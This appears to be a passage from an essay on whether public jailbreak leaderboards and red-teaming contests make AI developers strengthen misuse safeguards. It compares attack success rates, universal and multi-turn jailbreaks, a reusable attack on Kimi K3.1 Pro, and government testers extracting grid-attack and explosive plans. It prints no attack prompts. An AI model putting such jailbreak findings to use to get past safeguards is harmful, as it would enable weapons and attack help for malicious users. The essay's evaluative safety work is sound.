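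Developers may soon have a common way to settle such arguments. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to rate each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Security teams already rate software flaws in much the same way. A low-ranked company would find it harder to dismiss a leaderboard that weighted jailbreaks by severity.

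Neither Google nor SpaceXAI has announced a change that it attributes to the ranking. In FAR.AI's data, the red-teamer's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. Publication could not have caused that improvement, because SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.5 before the leaderboard opened. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

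Google has released new models since then. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests models against private sets of jailbreaks and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026 that chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons on Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These scores suggest that Google is still behind OpenAI, but they don't show how much either company's safeguards have changed since July.

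An earlier FAR.AI test comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. In 2025, FAR.AI measured how often models would try to persuade people on harmful topics, such as radicalization, when a user simply asked them to. It then gave its results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newly released GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried far less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in a later round, GPT and Claude had improved but Gemini had become worse.

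The first drop followed a private report, so publicity may have contributed nothing to it, and new models might have improved anyway. The second result is harder to reconcile with the idea that embarrassment makes developers improve, because Google had received the same kind of information as its rivals and its models still got worse on the test.

Other companies have left publicly known weaknesses open. *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's report on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that a jailbreak published for the previous model worked unchanged on the new one. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. In November, more than three months after FAR.AI published its standard, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported a similar failure in a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. The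 model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% of requests that used a single reusable attack.

These failures show that a public standard hasn't been enough to make every leading developer meet it. Neither model was among the four on the original leaderboard, though, so being ranked could still have an effect.

### Progress that began before the leaderboard

Safeguards on some models had improved considerably by the time FAR.AI ranked them. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and about 7 hours to jailbreak the second. They still broke every system they tested. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" because it depends on the attackers' skill and what they already know.

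Davies credits the progress to investment in engineering. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, so building smarter models didn't automatically give companies better safeguards. Biological misuse content took about 5 hours to elicit and other harmful content about 10 minutes, which suggests that companies also put their effort where they feared the most harm.

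Davies gave the talk in December 2025, nearly eight months before FAR.AI's leaderboard opened, so the leaderboard can't have caused these gains. Timm and colleagues likewise attribute the strongest safeguards in their test to more than a year of work. Anthropic deployed a system of trained filters in May 2025, and OpenAI added layered defenses to one of its products that July. Other public rankings already existed, but nothing in either account suggests that they caused the improvements.

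Governments can give developers a much stronger reason to improve their safeguards than a ranking can, because they can cut a company off from its customers. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, citing national security, and Anthropic took the model offline for several weeks. An Axios article quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison mentioned making Anthropic's models impossible to jailbreak as one way to resolve the dispute, but warned that this might not be achievable. The dispute probably doesn't explain most of Anthropic's good result, however, because Claude Opus 4.8 also withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test.

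In a more recent public contest, held on Gray Swan's site between November 16 and 27, 2026, thousands of people made 5.7 million attempts to break a group of models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3% on the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4% on the weakest. Even at 0.3%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

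Such contests may improve safeguards by giving developers new attacks to train on, whether or not anyone publishes the scores. Publishing them could add to the pressure on developers to improve. To separate the two effects, FAR.AI could test a large number of models, send every developer its results, and publicly name only a random half of the models. If the named models improved more by the next round, including against attacks their developers hadn't seen, publicity would be the likely reason.

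### What buyers and governments can do with a ranking

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the minimum standard when they buy AI systems, or use the results to decide which models to test more thoroughly. No government has publicly said it has done either.

Developers do need a common standard for judging safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, finds no agreed way to tell whether safeguards work or how they compare between models. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* argues for clear tests by analogy with the rest of machine learning, where well-defined problems and evaluations have sped up progress. The analogy supports testing more directly than it supports publishing which developers scored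 worst, and ordinary machine learning has no attackers who could use the published results.

In *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Gliha and Freeman (2026) describe how staff of the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. A ranking could help an agency like this choose what to test, but it can't replace the agency's own testing.

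Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduces a Safety Index to help companies choose which AI models to buy. The index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, so a model can't rank first by refusing everything. Four of its five tests are adapted from public ones, which makes it easy for developers to tune their models to much of what it measures.

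The index also shows how a test designed around attackers can mislead buyers. Artificial Analysis runs closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, but runs open-weight models without any filters. This is realistic for a criminal, who would leave the filters out, but it makes the comparison much less useful to a bank that plans to add a filter to an open-weight model.

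### Rankings from companies that sell defenses

The lemons argument holds only if buyers can trust the ranking. Several companies that publish rankings of models' weaknesses also sell products to protect those models, so they benefit when every model looks unsafe without added protection.

F5, which sells security software for AI, updates its leaderboards every month. *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails* (F5, 2025) includes both the rankings and a warning that defenders without automated systems "will struggle to keep up". It also reports that Gemini's security score had risen from the low 40s to about 50 with a new version, and GPT's from between 66 and 68 to about 70. These scores are limited evidence that ranked models improve, but without unranked models for comparison, nobody can tell whether the leaderboard contributed to the increases.

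F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, and another feature in the same issue described a jailbreak. One page could give an attacker both a weak target and a method to try. FAR.AI was more careful to keep rankings separate from attack methods.

Cisco, another seller of AI security products, launched its own leaderboard in March 2026. Its report *Proprietary problems* tested 15 closed models and illustrates how much a vendor's choices can affect a ranking. Single-message attacks succeeded about equally often against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%). When the attacker could continue the conversation, the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. The success rate of these longer attacks against Grok 4.1 Fast was about 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on. A vendor could make a competitor or partner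 look better or worse by choosing a setting, without reporting anything false.

Cisco reported results for both kinds of attack, so readers can compare them. It also concluded that every model was at some risk from longer attacks, which helps to sell additional protection. The finding is still probably correct, because the UK AI Security Institute, which has nothing to sell, also broke every system it tried. F5 and FAR.AI similarly agree on the strongest and weakest of the models they both tested.

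The conflict is greater when a company ranks its own product. On December 2, 2026, Gray Swan added a result to its prompt-injection benchmark for a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet", a name the company uses for its own hardened models. The version without that label was the easiest model to break in the company's November contest. Because the test items are private, readers have to trust the company to keep them from the staff who build Cygnet. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, but it would be more convincing if an outside laboratory tested Cygnet on attacks that Gray Swan has never seen.
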